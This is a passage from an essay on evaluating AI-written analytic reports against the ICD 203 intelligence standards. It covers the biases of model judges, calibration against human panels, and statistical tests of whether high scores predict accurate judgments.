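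For most standards, the judge also needs the sources. Ariadne's judge is supposed to score whether claims go beyond the evidence, but it can't do that if it has only the note's own description of the evidence. The developers don't state whether it is given the underlying documents. For Alternatives, the judge should also get the evaluators' list of plausible rivals. Otherwise it has to generate the rivals itself, and if it is similar to the model that wrote the report, it may miss the same ones.

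### Length and self-preference

Studies that Xu and colleagues cite, including one from 2025 by Tripathi and colleagues, found that model judges tend to score longer answers higher. But a longer report isn't necessarily padded. In an example from Chen and colleagues, security analysts called a short summary of a cyberattack too sparse to act on and preferred a longer one that explained who the attackers were. A judge would have been right to score the longer summary higher.

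Length bias is therefore a preference for length that human raters with the same material don't share. The evaluator can detect it by subtracting the human score from the judge's score for each report and checking whether the difference grows with length. Ariadne's instruction to ignore length may help, but its developers report no test of it. The similar instruction about the order of levels failed, which is a reason to doubt this one.

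Self-preference means that a judge gives higher scores to text from its own model or a closely related one. Xu and colleagues cite two 2025 studies on this, and a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues that offers an explanation. Language models tend to favor text to which they assign a high probability, and a model usually assigns a high probability to its own text. This implies that removing the writer's name from the report won't solve the problem.

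A model might also score its own reports higher because they are better. Two writers, two judges and a human panel are enough to separate these possibilities. In this invented example, models A and B each write a batch of reports on the same questions, and everyone scores both batches:

| Scorer | A's reports | B's reports | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 3.6 | 3.7 | −0.1 |
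| Human panel | 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.1 |

The panel scores A's reports 0.1 points higher than B's. Model A scores its own reports 0.5 points higher than B's, so it favors them by 0.4. Model B scores its own reports 0.1 points higher than A's, although the panel scores them 0.1 lower, so it favors them by 0.2. Without the panel's scores, the evaluator would know only that the two judges differ by 0.6 points, not how much of the difference came from each judge's bias.

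The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different company's model family than the writer's. If the evaluation compares several writers, there may be no judge unrelated to all of them. The evaluator can then use judges from two or three families and publish their scores separately. Ariadne uses a Claude model as its judge, and its developers don't state which model writes the notes. If Claude also writes them, the scores may be too high.

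### A judge for security reports

No published study seems to have compared a model judge with human raters on ICD 203, but two have tested judges on related kinds of report. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) introduces MESSALA, a judge for reports written in security operation centers, the teams that watch an organization's networks for attacks. When an alert goes off, an analyst investigates and writes a report on whether it matters.

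The researchers first drew up a checklist from 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. Much of the checklist resembles ICD 203. The practitioners wanted a clear conclusion, evidence that visibly led to it, and an account of the other explanations the analyst had examined.

MESSALA scores each checklist item in two ways. In the first pass, a model reads the report and the item and gives a score from 1 to 5. In the second, the model breaks the item into specific points to confirm in that report. If the report attributes an alert to maintenance, for instance, the model checks whether the maintenance happened at the right time and whether it would produce the traffic that set off the alert. A final model call combines both results into the item's score.

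Okada and colleagues tested it on 50 reports, 40 real and 10 written by a language model. Practitioners, usually about three per report, scored 10 to 15 items in each, which gave 755 average scores to compare with the judge's. The table shows the rank correlation with these scores, where 1 means the same ranking, and the typical error in points (the root mean square error). The simple prompt is the first pass used alone.

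| Judge model | Correlation, simple prompt | Correlation, MESSALA | Error, simple prompt | Error, MESSALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.52 | 1.06 |

With the two GPT-4.1 models, the elaborate method hardly improved the ranking but cut the error by more than a quarter. With the simple prompt, the models tended to give everything high scores, which a correlation doesn't measure. If reports need a minimum score to pass, a lenient judge can rank them well and still pass most of the bad ones. Even the lowest error was 0.88 points, which is nearly a whole level.

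The correlations may also overstate how well the judge tells good reports from bad ones. The researchers pooled all 755 scores across different checklist items. If nearly every report gives the time of the alert and few discuss how to prevent another, a judge could get a decent correlation just by scoring the first item high and the second low. Calculating the correlation separately for each item would avoid this, but 50 reports, each with different items, were too few to do so.

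It is also hard to know how good a correlation of 0.6 is, because Okada and colleagues don't report how well the practitioners agreed with one another. In a trial of the checklist on ten reports, two raters agreed on whether an item was satisfied just over 60 percent of the time. Okada and colleagues also say that two of them "processed" 30 of the 50 reports, so it is unclear how independent those human scores were of the people who built the judge.

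In a second test, the researchers damaged 44 good reports, for example by deleting the reasoning that linked the evidence to the conclusion but keeping the conclusion. MESSALA's comments clearly identified 29 of the faults, partly identified 9 and missed 6. Comments from the simple prompt clearly identified 16, partly identified 15 and missed 13. One report mentioned a device's role and known weaknesses but never explained how a failure would affect the building. The simple prompt accepted those details as an explanation of why the device mattered, while MESSALA's comments identified the omission.

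This is encouraging for a judge of Logic, although the researchers themselves decided which comments counted as identifying a fault. They also don't report how often MESSALA found faults in the undamaged versions. A judge that reported faults in everything would have done well on this test, and MESSALA does have some tendency to over-criticize, as one practitioner said that it sometimes made too much of minor issues.

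Three practitioners rated the comments on 18 reports. They scored MESSALA higher than the simple prompt for being specific (4.67 against 2.67 out of 5) but slightly lower for accuracy (3.67 against 4.00). A language model rated the comments on all the reports and scored MESSALA higher for accuracy too (4.41 against 4.15). With only three practitioners, the difference in their accuracy scores could be due to chance, but the model may have rated MESSALA's comments as more accurate because they were more detailed.

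Scoring one report on ten checklist items with GPT-4.1 mini cost about 4 cents and took a little over three minutes. MESSALA's judge reads only the report, not the network logs behind it, so even if its scores agreed well with practitioners', that wouldn't show that the report was right about the alert.

### A judge for threat research

CyberThreat-Eval, by Chen and colleagues, used GPT-4o to judge short accounts of who carried out an attack and how. The model compared each account with the original article and scored it from 1 to 5 for relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity, coherence and attribution. Unlike MESSALA's judge, it had a source, but it scored all six criteria in one answer, which exposes the scores to order effects. CyberThreat-Eval says the judge also had to justify its decisions, but the published output format has room only for the six scores.

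Their figure of more than 95 percent agreement with experts can't be compared with MESSALA's results, because the experts only reviewed the judge's verdicts. The researchers also used the experts' comments to revise the judge's instructions, and they describe no separate set of articles for testing the final version. Instructions adjusted to fit 100 examples may work less well on new ones.

GPT-4o graded accounts written by itself and three other OpenAI models. It didn't obviously favor its own work, which got the lowest score on every criterion for both kinds of account. For the accounts of who was responsible, it gave itself 1.5 for relevance and the other three between 2.5 and 4.0. But independent human graders might have scored its accounts even lower, so this doesn't rule out self-preference.

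Even if the judge applied the rubric perfectly, it could give full marks for comprehensiveness to an account that an analyst would call thin. The rubric required only the important details of the original article, whereas the experts also wanted background that the article might not include. The attribution scores aren't comparable across the two kinds of account, because attribution meant linking details to the article in accounts of who was responsible, but naming the right attacker in accounts of how the attack happened.

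### Calibrating to human scores

A judge that is consistently too generous can still be useful if the evaluator knows by how much. Ariadne's developers took their approach from *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), a method first published in 2024. *LLM-Rubric* trains a correction on human scores, but Ariadne's developers left out that step.

Hashemi and colleagues applied it to conversations in which an AI system helped users with Microsoft's cloud software. They asked GPT-3.5 nine questions about each conversation, one at a time. Eight covered qualities such as conciseness and the quality of citations, and the ninth asked how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible answer instead of just its top choice. If the model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to scores of 2, 3 and 4, the expected score is 0.1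 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.3.

A small neural network then uses the probabilities from all nine questions to predict how a particular person would answer. Some of its parameters are shared across all the human raters and others are specific to each rater, so it can learn, for example, that one rater almost never gives a 4. The researchers trained it on 741 sets of ratings that 24 people gave to 250 simulated conversations.

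The corrected scores for user satisfaction had a typical error of less than half a point, about half the error of the raw scores. Correcting the satisfaction question alone helped, but the researchers said it "still works poorly". Most of the improvement came from the other eight questions. This supports scoring the standards separately even when the evaluator wants only an overall grade.

Collecting the 741 human ratings for a similar correction would take about 46 working days at the 16 reports a day that raters managed in *Better Together*. A quicker correction is to subtract the judge's average excess on each standard. If the judge averages 3.9 for Logic and the panel averages 3.1, the evaluator subtracts 0.8 from each of the judge's Logic scores. This makes minimum scores meaningful again without changing the ranking. With GPT-4.1, MESSALA reduced the error but barely changed the ranking,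 so subtracting the average excess might have achieved much of the same improvement.

A correction can use only the information in the judge's answers, so if the judge gives the same answers for a sound argument and a broken one, the network can't tell them apart. A correction also reproduces the errors of the people it learned from. If they gave extra points for fluent writing, the corrected judge will too. And it may stop working when a new model writes the reports, because the judge may overrate some models' reports and not others'.

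### Why repeating a judge is not like adding raters

Averaging ten runs of a model judge reduces the random noise that changes from run to run. It does not remove the judge's bias about a particular report, such as scoring it too high because its tone is confident, since that bias is the same in every run. Ten runs of one judge are therefore not equivalent to a panel of ten human raters, whose average is more reliable than a single rater's score.

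Let true quality vary across reports with a variance of 1, each judge's bias per report have a variance of 0.5, and the noise in a single run have a variance of 1. The average of k runs of one judge has this variance:

1 + 0.5 + 1/k

Only the noise shrinks. For k independent raters, each with a bias of their own, both kinds of error shrink:

1 + 0.5/k + 1/k

The next table shows how this affects the scores. Agreement is the expected correlation between the scores and those from a repeat of the whole exercise, using the same judge or a new panel of raters. The last column is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality.

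| Method | Total variance | Agreement | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, 1 run | 2.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| One judge, 10 runs | 1.60 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| One judge, unlimited runs | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 independent raters | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 independent raters | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Averaging repeated runs of one judge doesn't remove a bias that every run shares. The average of ten runs correlates at 0.94 with the average of another ten, compared with 0.87 for ten independent raters. But true quality accounts for only 0.63 of the variance in the judge's average, compared with 0.87 for the raters. Even unlimited runs do no better than three independent raters. The Spearman-Brown formula correctly predicts the 0.94 from a reliability of 0.60 for one run, but it predicts only agreement and can't separate true quality from the shared bias.

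Xu and colleagues found something similar in practice. With settings that make a model answer almost identically each time, ten runs in the same order gave only 8 percent of the improvement in agreement with humans that ten different orders gave. Three different orders gave 70 percent, and five gave 87 percent. Changing the order helps because part of the bias then varies between runs and averages out, but a bias toward confident prose stays the same in any order.

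Judges from different model families should help more if their biases differ. If half of the bias variance in the example is common to all models, the total variance with ten different models is 1 + 0.25 + 0.025 + 0.1 = 1.375, and true quality accounts for 0.73 of it. That share is between those for one judge and for ten independent raters. Human raters can also share a bias, so their figure of 0.87 is a best case.

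### Testing a judge against a human panel

The evaluator first sets everything about the judge, including the exact model version, the instructions, the orders of the levels and the number of runs. The evaluator then collects a sample of reports by the models whose work the judge will grade. The sample should include both weak and good reports and be divided in two. The evaluator uses one part to improve the instructions and work out any correction, and leaves the other unused until the judge is final, so that the result doesn't depend on examples already used to improve the instructions.

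At least three people then score the reports independently, before seeing any of the judge's scores or reasons. They should have the same sources, task card and level descriptions as the judge. If they have less, they might disagree with the judge only because it had information they lacked.

The evaluator should compare the judge's scores with the panel's one standard at a time, since a judge may score Relevance accurately and Logic poorly. For each standard, the evaluator calculates the average difference from the panel, the typical error and the correlation. The average difference shows whether the judge scores too high, and the correlation shows whether it ranks the reports as the panel does.

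An unreliable panel limits the correlation that any judge can reach. If the panel's errors are unrelated to the judge's, then:

correlation with the panel = correlation with true quality × √R

Here R is the reliability of the panel's average. The average panel of three in *Better Together* had a reliability of 0.61 for total scores, so even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.78. For a single standard the limit would usually be lower.

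A more direct test compares the judge with a human rater. With four raters, the evaluator sets one aside and measures how well that person and the judge each match the average of the other three, then repeats this for each rater. A judge that matches as well as the people do can reasonably replace one of them on that standard. It can't replace the whole panel, because there would be no human ratings left to dilute its bias.

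If the standard has a minimum, the evaluator also needs to count the errors in each direction. For 60 invented reports scored on Logic, the result might be:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Panel passes | 45 | 3 |
| Panel fails | 4 | 8 |

The judge agrees with the panel on 53 reports, or 88 percent, but a judge that passed every report would agree on 80 percent. More importantly, the judge passes 4 of the 12 reports with bad logic. With only 12 such reports, the true rate of wrongly passing them could be anywhere from about 10 to 65 percent, so a useful test of a minimum needs many more failing reports than a random sample is likely to contain. The evaluator can add some on purpose, but then has to report the error rates for passing and failing reports separately, because the overall agreement depends on the mix.

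Next, the evaluator checks whether the gap between judge and panel depends on the report's length or on which model wrote it. Someone should also read the reports with the largest gaps, since the judge is sometimes right and the panel wrong. Any corrections to the panel's scores should come from people who don't know which score was the judge's. They should also review some reports where the two agreed, because if they review only disagreements, the corrections can only move the panel's scores toward the judge's.

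The evaluator should decide in advance what result is good enough for each standard, and have human raters score any standard on which the judge falls short. The evaluator should test the judge again when the judge model changes version, even if the instructions stay the same. The judge also needs a new test when a new model writes the assessments, but a smaller batch of new human scores may be enough to show whether the judge has become more lenient.

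## Testing whether high scores go with sound reasoning and correct judgments

A model judge that matches a human panel is only as good as the panel's scores, which are useful if high-scoring reports are better reasoned and more often right than the rest. Few people have tested this for human analysts or language models, and the published tests are small. An evaluator can run a better test, but it requires questions with known answers and far more reports than most people would expect.

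### Three assumptions

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, find three assumptions behind the belief that ICD 203 improves analysis:

1. Different people can apply the standards consistently.
2. The standards capture the key elements of good reasoning.
3. Good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, the highest-scoring reports might be the best reasoned and still be wrong because a foreign government planted false evidence.

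The researchers tested consistency and reasoning in two experiments a year before *Better Together* appeared, and left accuracy for a later study. As far as they knew, nobody had tested the standards empirically before, although ICD 203 had been in force for eleven years.

### Two experiments with student raters

Members of the SWARM Project's research team wrote the reports during early tests of the project's online platform, working alone or together on self-contained problems like those in *Better Together*. They also rated the quality of one another's reports from 0 to 100. Marcoci and colleagues treated the raters as experts and their average rating as a close approximation of the true quality of the reasoning.

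Forty-one postgraduate students in London, who knew marking rubrics but not intelligence work, took part in the first experiment. They had about half an hour to read the Rating Scale and ask what its terms meant. Each student then scored two reports, except for one who scored only one, so each of the 27 reports had three raters.

The second experiment had 36 new students and 13 of the same reports. This time the students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on scores for a practice report. Each student then scored one report alone. Some volunteers didn't turn up, so only ten of the reports had three raters.

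The researchers added up the ratings and also combined them with a method they call weighted, in which a report reached a given level only if it met a minimum on every standard. The minimums were stricter for evidence and reasoning than for communication.

| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (ICC), plain sum | 0.294 | 0.612 |
| 95 percent interval | −0.330 to 0.654 | −0.101 to 0.894 |
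| Agreement (ICC), weighted | about 0 | 0.491 |
| Correlation with expert scores, plain sum | 0.293 | 0.614 |
| Correlation with expert scores, weighted | 0.262 | 0.512 |

An ICC can be negative when raters differ more over the same report than the reports differ from each other, and a negative ICC counts as zero. The figures with training, except the correlations, are for the ten reports that had three raters.

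These ICCs appear to describe the average of three raters, because some of the published intervals reach values that are impossible for a single-rater ICC. The Spearman-Brown formula converts them to about 0.12 for one untrained rater and 0.34 for one trained rater. The second figure is close to the 0.366 in *Better Together*, which makes it somewhat less likely that either is a fluke. Marcoci and colleagues say that training made a negligible difference to a rater working alone. The conversion suggests that training did improve reliability, although 0.34 is still poor.

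The weighted method produced less agreement than the plain sum in both experiments, at least where three people rated each report. This matters when setting minimums, because a one-level disagreement on a single standard can then raise or lower the whole report's rating.

Training also helped unevenly. Raters agreed more on Uncertainty, Alternatives, Relevance and Visual, but they still disagreed substantially on Sourcing, Logic and Accuracy. Serious mistakes in Sourcing or Logic are the most likely to mislead a reader.

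### How much the training explains

The researchers chose the 13 reports for the second experiment because raters had agreed about them least in the first. A report can end up in that group by chance, if one of its raters is harsh and the other lenient. New raters would then tend to agree better even without training. The untrained ICC for these 13 reports was about zero, so comparing it with 0.612 exaggerates the effect of training.

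The average gap between two raters' totals is a fairer measure. Out of 24 points, it was 5.4 for all 27 reports in the first experiment and 5.6 for the 13, so luck in selecting the 13 can't explain much of the drop to 4.1 with training. The improvement looks real, but it rests on only 33 pairs of raters and could still be due to chance.

The ICC of 0.612 may also be inflated because students who had practiced together then scored the same report. If one group settled on a lenient reading of the scale and another on a strict one, the lenient group's report would get three high scores and the strict group's report three low ones. That would raise the ICC even if the reports were equally good. Having the members of each practice group score different reports would have avoided this.

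The improved match with the experts is also uncertain. A correlation of 0.614 across 13 reports has a 95 percent confidence interval of very roughly 0.1 to 0.9, and a correlation of 0.293 across 27 reports has one of about −0.1 to 0.6. The intervals overlap so much that both results could easily come from the same underlying correlation.

The expert scores are the project team's opinion of its own work. The experts agreed well with each other (an ICC of 0.794 for three of them), but they had discussed the problems and reports at length, so their judgments weren't independent. People who build a platform for careful argument may also like the same things as the people who wrote the Rating Scale. The correlation would then reflect shared taste, not necessarily sound reasoning. The problems had correct solutions, so counting how often the high-scoring reports reached them would have been more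 informative.

### Does following the process make analysts right?

Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (2014) quotes the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who wrote that the intelligence agencies had placed a "massive institutional bet" on their theory that analysts who follow the official process will be more accurate. Friedman and Zeckhauser think it reasonable to expect this, but point out that a group of analysts could have excellent tradecraft and still be wrong. They also object to listing accuracy among the tradecraft standards, because nobody can test whether tradecraft leads to accuracy unless the two are defined separately.

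The intelligence scholars Mark Lowenthal and John Gentry doubt that the standards were worth imposing. As Marcoci and colleagues report their views, Lowenthal finds the standards mostly common sense. He thinks analysis aims at wisdom and insight, which tighter procedures cannot produce. Gentry argues that analysts followed most of the standards long before Congress required them, and that such reforms can create new problems.

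In the first experiment, educated people read the scale and then disagreed about nearly everything. This counts against the common-sense objection but doesn't refute it, because a principle can be obvious and still hard to grade. Most people accept that a conclusion should follow from its evidence, but they often disagree about whether a particular conclusion does.

Other critics say the standards address the wrong failure, because policymakers had ignored or overridden the analysts. They cite, for example, Curve Ball, the main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. When an official who had met him raised doubts, a CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curve Ball had said. A better source note might not have changed much.

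Defenders of the standards have mostly offered testimony that they work. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the introduction of ICD 203, said that data on thousands of products showed analysis was getting better. But as far as outsiders can tell, those data were grades on the standards themselves, so they can't show that the standards lead analysts to correct judgments. Tucker (2008) cites the estimate on Iran's nuclear program to show what the standards can accomplish. A single estimate is weak evidence, and good tradecraft wouldn't prove that its conclusions were correct.

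The most relevant claim comes from the historian Richard Immerman, who says a small set of studies seemed to show a correlation between outstanding tradecraft and accuracy. Marcoci and colleagues couldn't get access to those studies. Tucker and Immerman had both worked in ODNI's standards group, according to *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, a 2026 book by Marchio, who was also in the group and led the 2014 rewrite of ICD 203. Working there gave Tucker and Immerman a close view of the program and also a stake in it.

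Marcoci and colleagues partly side with the defenders, saying that critics ask too much of a reform and that ICD 203 has delivered at least marginal improvements. Their experiments tested whether people can grade reports consistently, not whether anyone's analysis improved, so they don't support this view.

Evidence from outside the grading program is mixed. ICD 203 tells analysts to use reasoning techniques that expose and reduce bias, and the CIA's primer lists twelve. Marcoci and colleagues cite a review by Stephen Coulthart, who found that researchers had studied six of the twelve. He found credible studies of only three, and only one had worked consistently in experiments.

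Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, distinguish between holding analysts accountable for how they reach conclusions and for whether those conclusions are accurate. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared these approaches in a ten-month forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be accountable for their process, their results, both or neither. Forecasters with any form of accountability did better than those with none, and accountability for results improved accuracy. This is a good reason to track whether assessments turn out to be correct, but it doesn't settle whether reports with high grades are right more often, because the forecasters weren't writing intelligence reports or following ICD 203.

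### Objections to keeping score

ODNI could test whether high scores go with correct judgments by comparing the grades in its database with later events, but nobody has published such a comparison. Marchio writes that between 1947 and 1970 the agencies used "postmortems" and "validity studies" to assess the accuracy of their judgments, and eventually gave them up.

Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, say that many people in the agencies resist measurement and prefer that experts critically review the analysis. They warn that in other complex fields, people often draw lessons from such reviews that measurement shows to be wrong.

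Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend assessing many probability estimates together. They accept the common objection to measurement that a single probability can't be right or wrong, since an analyst who calls an event unlikely may just have been unlucky if it happens. Luck matters less over many estimates, just as a poker player who misjudges the odds will win some hands but won't come out ahead over a whole year.

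Others say that every intelligence question is unique, so past results mean nothing. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that the aim is to measure the analysts, not the events. If the same question kept coming up, the agencies could calculate the probability from past cases and wouldn't need anyone's judgment.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also think the scoring is affordable. A CIA official estimated that scoring nearly twenty years of national estimates would mean checking at least 25,000 judgments. They say that four people, each checking one judgment a day, would more than keep pace. With weekends off, it would take five or six people, which barely weakens their argument.

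The strongest objection is that many intelligence questions don't have clean answers. Van Gelder (2019), in *How to Track and Share Forecasting Performance*, notes that an election has a winner on a known date, but that turning a typical intelligence question into one that events will settle loses much of the original question. He still finds Friedman and Zeckhauser's case pretty compelling. The loss is tolerable in a test of model-written reports, because the evaluator can choose questions that events will settle. The result then applies to questions of that kind, and may not carry over to a report on what a government's new doctrine means.

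### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score. Write p for the stated probability, and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Over N forecasts the score is:

B = (1/N) × sum of (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

The rule rewards honesty. If an analyst believes the probability is p but states q, the score the analyst should expect is:

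p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when analysts state their real belief. An analyst who believes an event is 70 percent likely and says so has an expected score of 0.21, which worsens to 0.25 if the analyst says 90 percent to sound decisive.

The first term depends on how predictable the event is, and no skill can remove it. The best possible score is 0.25 for coin tosses and 1/13 × 12/13, or 0.071, for guessing whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace. (Friedman and Zeckhauser print 0.077, which is 1/13.) Brier scores are therefore comparable only for people or models that answered the same questions, or at least equally predictable ones.

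A good score requires both calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. They discriminate if they give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says "10 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

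Most reports use words instead of numbers. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest scoring each likelihood term as the middle of its range. With the ranges in the 2015 version of ICD 203, this gives:

| Term | Probability used | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| roughly even chance | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| likely | 67.5% | 0.106 | 0.456 |
| very likely | 87.5% | 0.016 | 0.766 |
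| almost certain | 97% | 0.001 | 0.941 |

Midpoints are crude, since "likely" might have meant 56 or 79 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser also suggest that analysts could record an exact number for internal use without publishing it. A model can do the same in a separate field, as long as the number fits the word readers see. If a report says only that something "could" happen, several people can each write down the probability they think the report implies, and the evaluator can use the average.

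### Known-answer tests for model-written reports

An evaluator can use training exercises with a written solution, or real questions about the future. Exercises give results immediately, and the solution shows which facts a good report had to connect. But many exercises have been public for years, so a model may have seen their solutions in training. Writing new ones is safer. The evaluator can also ask the model each question without the documents, and drop any question it answers correctly more often than it would by guessing.

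Forecasts avoid this problem if the event is still in the future when the model writes, but graders then have to wait for the outcome. Using past events and hiding later documents is quicker, but the model may have learned the outcome in training. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, filters out questions where this could have happened. It scores each forecast by the Brier rule, and separately measures how many of the key events the agent identified and how precise its sources were. This design is good because it lets researchers compare the reasoning behind correct and incorrect forecasts. However, so few questions remain for each model after filtering that *WorldReasoner* describes those comparisons as exploratory.

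An early study shows why it helps graders to know the correct answer. Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, gave language models three exercises that analysts train on. Each has between 41 and 111 short field reports, many of them irrelevant, and a hidden plot to uncover. In one, the reports point to a ship that may be carrying a dangerous cargo to Boston. The models described the ship and the people around it, but never guessed what it might be carrying. They generally summarized the reports well but missed the plot, even with software that organized the evidence.

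The researchers had GPT-4 score the results from 1 to 7. On the largest exercise, the full system's output got 2 for relevance, 2 for coverage and 5 for thoughtfulness. On another exercise, it got 1, 1 and 4 on the same criteria. If GPT-4 had scored only thoughtfulness, these reports would have looked decent.

Comparing the text with the solution automatically didn't work either. BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, gave one response 0.81 against the correct solution, and 0.80 and 0.81 against the solutions to the other two exercises, apparently because all three exercises were about terrorist plots. A checker has to look for the particular facts and links in the solution.

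The study's results are dated because it used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and smaller models of the time. Early tests with OpenAI's o1 already looked much better.

In a new test, raters should finish scoring before they learn the answers. Someone who knows that the port closed will find the argument for closure more convincing. The evaluator should also decide in advance which total or minimums count as a high score.

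The test should compare several reports on each question, because otherwise easy questions can create a false link between scores and accuracy. Suppose reports are right 80 percent of the time on easy questions and 40 percent on hard ones, whatever their score. Easy questions also tend to have better sources, so 50 of the 60 high-scoring reports are on easy questions, compared with 10 of the 40 low-scoring ones. The high-scoring reports will then be right 73 percent of the time and the low-scoring ones 50 percent. The score will seem to predict accuracy, even though high- and low-scoring reports are right equally often on questions of the same difficulty.

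### How many reports it takes

Here is an invented result from a test in which the two groups had equally difficult questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring reports | 39 | 21 | 65% |
| Low-scoring reports | 24 | 16 | 60% |

The high-scoring reports did better by 5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 60 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 40) = 0.099

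The 95 percent interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or from about −14 to +24 points. High scores might therefore go with a much higher chance of being right, or a noticeably lower one. An evaluator who reports that "high-scoring products were more accurate" would describe the sample correctly but mislead readers about the score. Reporting that the test found no relationship would be just as wrong.

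The evaluator would need roughly 1,500 reports in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points at the usual 5 percent significance level. At the 16 reports a day that raters managed in *Better Together*, each member of a panel of three would need about 190 working days to score all 3,000. In practice only a model judge could score that many, so the evaluator would be testing the judge's scores rather than the panel's.

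A large gap is much easier to detect. If high-scoring reports were right 70 percent of the time and low-scoring ones 50 percent, about 90 reports in each group would be enough. A test of a few hundred reports can therefore show whether high-scoring reports are right much more often. If it finds no gap, the evaluator can say that a very large one is unlikely, but cannot rule out a smaller one.

These calculations assume that each report is a separate piece of evidence. If a model writes 30 reports on the same question from the same documents, most will probably reach the same conclusion and be right or wrong together. An evaluator with 30 reports on each of 50 questions would then learn little more than from one report on each. Adding more questions is more useful than adding more reports per question.

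Counting right and wrong answers also ignores how much confidence the reports expressed. Suppose every high-scoring report in the example called its predicted outcome "very likely" and every low-scoring one called it "likely". With the midpoints above, the average Brier score is 0.278 for the high-scoring reports and 0.246 for the low-scoring ones. The high-scoring reports were right more often, but they were so overconfident that their average was worse than the 0.25 they would have received for saying 50 percent every time. A firm tone may well have helped them score high on the analytic standards.

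### Rated reasoning and correct answers in model output

Researchers have compared the quality of models' reasoning with the correctness of their answers, mostly on mathematics, science and logic problems. The results depend heavily on how the researchers measure quality.

Measures of how well the reasoning reads are poor predictors of correctness. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026), logical coherence had a correlation of −0.083 with correctness. Of the models tested, Phi-2 had the most coherent reasoning and the fewest correct answers. With only 28 data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.3, so a modest link is possible but a strong one isn't.

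*CoRA* (2026) tests whether linguistic features of a model's reasoning can predict if its answer is right. Its measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Many of the results on medical and general science questions were between 0.50 and 0.60. Results were better on mathematics, where one model reached 0.741 after training designed to make its stated confidence match its reasoning. Intelligence questions are probably more like the medical ones, since their answers depend on facts about the world that the wording of an argument doesn't reveal.

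Measures of what each step contributes are more closely related to accuracy. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) maps a model's claims and how they depend on each other. Claims were more accurate when more of the reasoning supported the solution (correlation 0.58). *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) measures the share of steps that belong to failed attempts. This share was related to accuracy in every model tested, on both mathematics and science. Shorter reasoning was also usually more accurate, so a judge that gives higher scores to longer reports may be rewarding less accurate reasoning.

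Someone grading assessments can use a similar measure. They can list the steps that lead to the main judgment and count how many the sources support, instead of asking whether the argument is coherent. This takes longer, but the result is more likely to be related to whether the judgment is right.

A correlation across models can also be misleading. In *SpatialChain* (2026), accuracy and reasoning quality had a correlation of 0.690 across nine models that answer questions about images. But quality was measured by overlap with the wording of a reference answer, and the two most accurate models had been trained on reasoning in that style. Without those two, the correlation was 0.445, which could easily be chance with seven models. An evaluator who trains a model on exemplary ICD 203 products could get the same effect, because the training could improve both its scores and its answers. To test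 whether the score helps to pick the better of two reports, the evaluator has to compare reports by the same model.

Having the right answer does not guarantee good reasoning either. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), giving models the correct answer in advance did not consistently improve the measured quality of their reasoning steps. On a set of school mathematics problems, quality fell for all four models. A correct conclusion is therefore weak evidence that a particular report is well argued, so an evaluator needs results from many reports before drawing any conclusion about the score.

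It also helps to test each standard separately, since some may predict accuracy and others may not. A standard that nearly every report meets can't do much to predict accuracy. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of the reasons people gave in forecasting tournaments, found that nearly all the explanations agreed with their forecasts, but only 19 percent used statistical reasoning. If every report by a model opens with a clear judgment and includes an approved likelihood word, those points raise all the totals equally, so the evaluator should look for a link with accuracy in the standards where the reports differ.

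## Testing whether the score rewards form over substance

Comparing scores with outcomes takes hundreds of reports, and even a clear result doesn't show what the raters were responding to. A more direct method is to change one thing about a report and see whether its score changes. If reversing the report's central argument leaves the score the same, but removing the headings lowers it, the score depends mostly on surface form.

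### Why language models strain the standards
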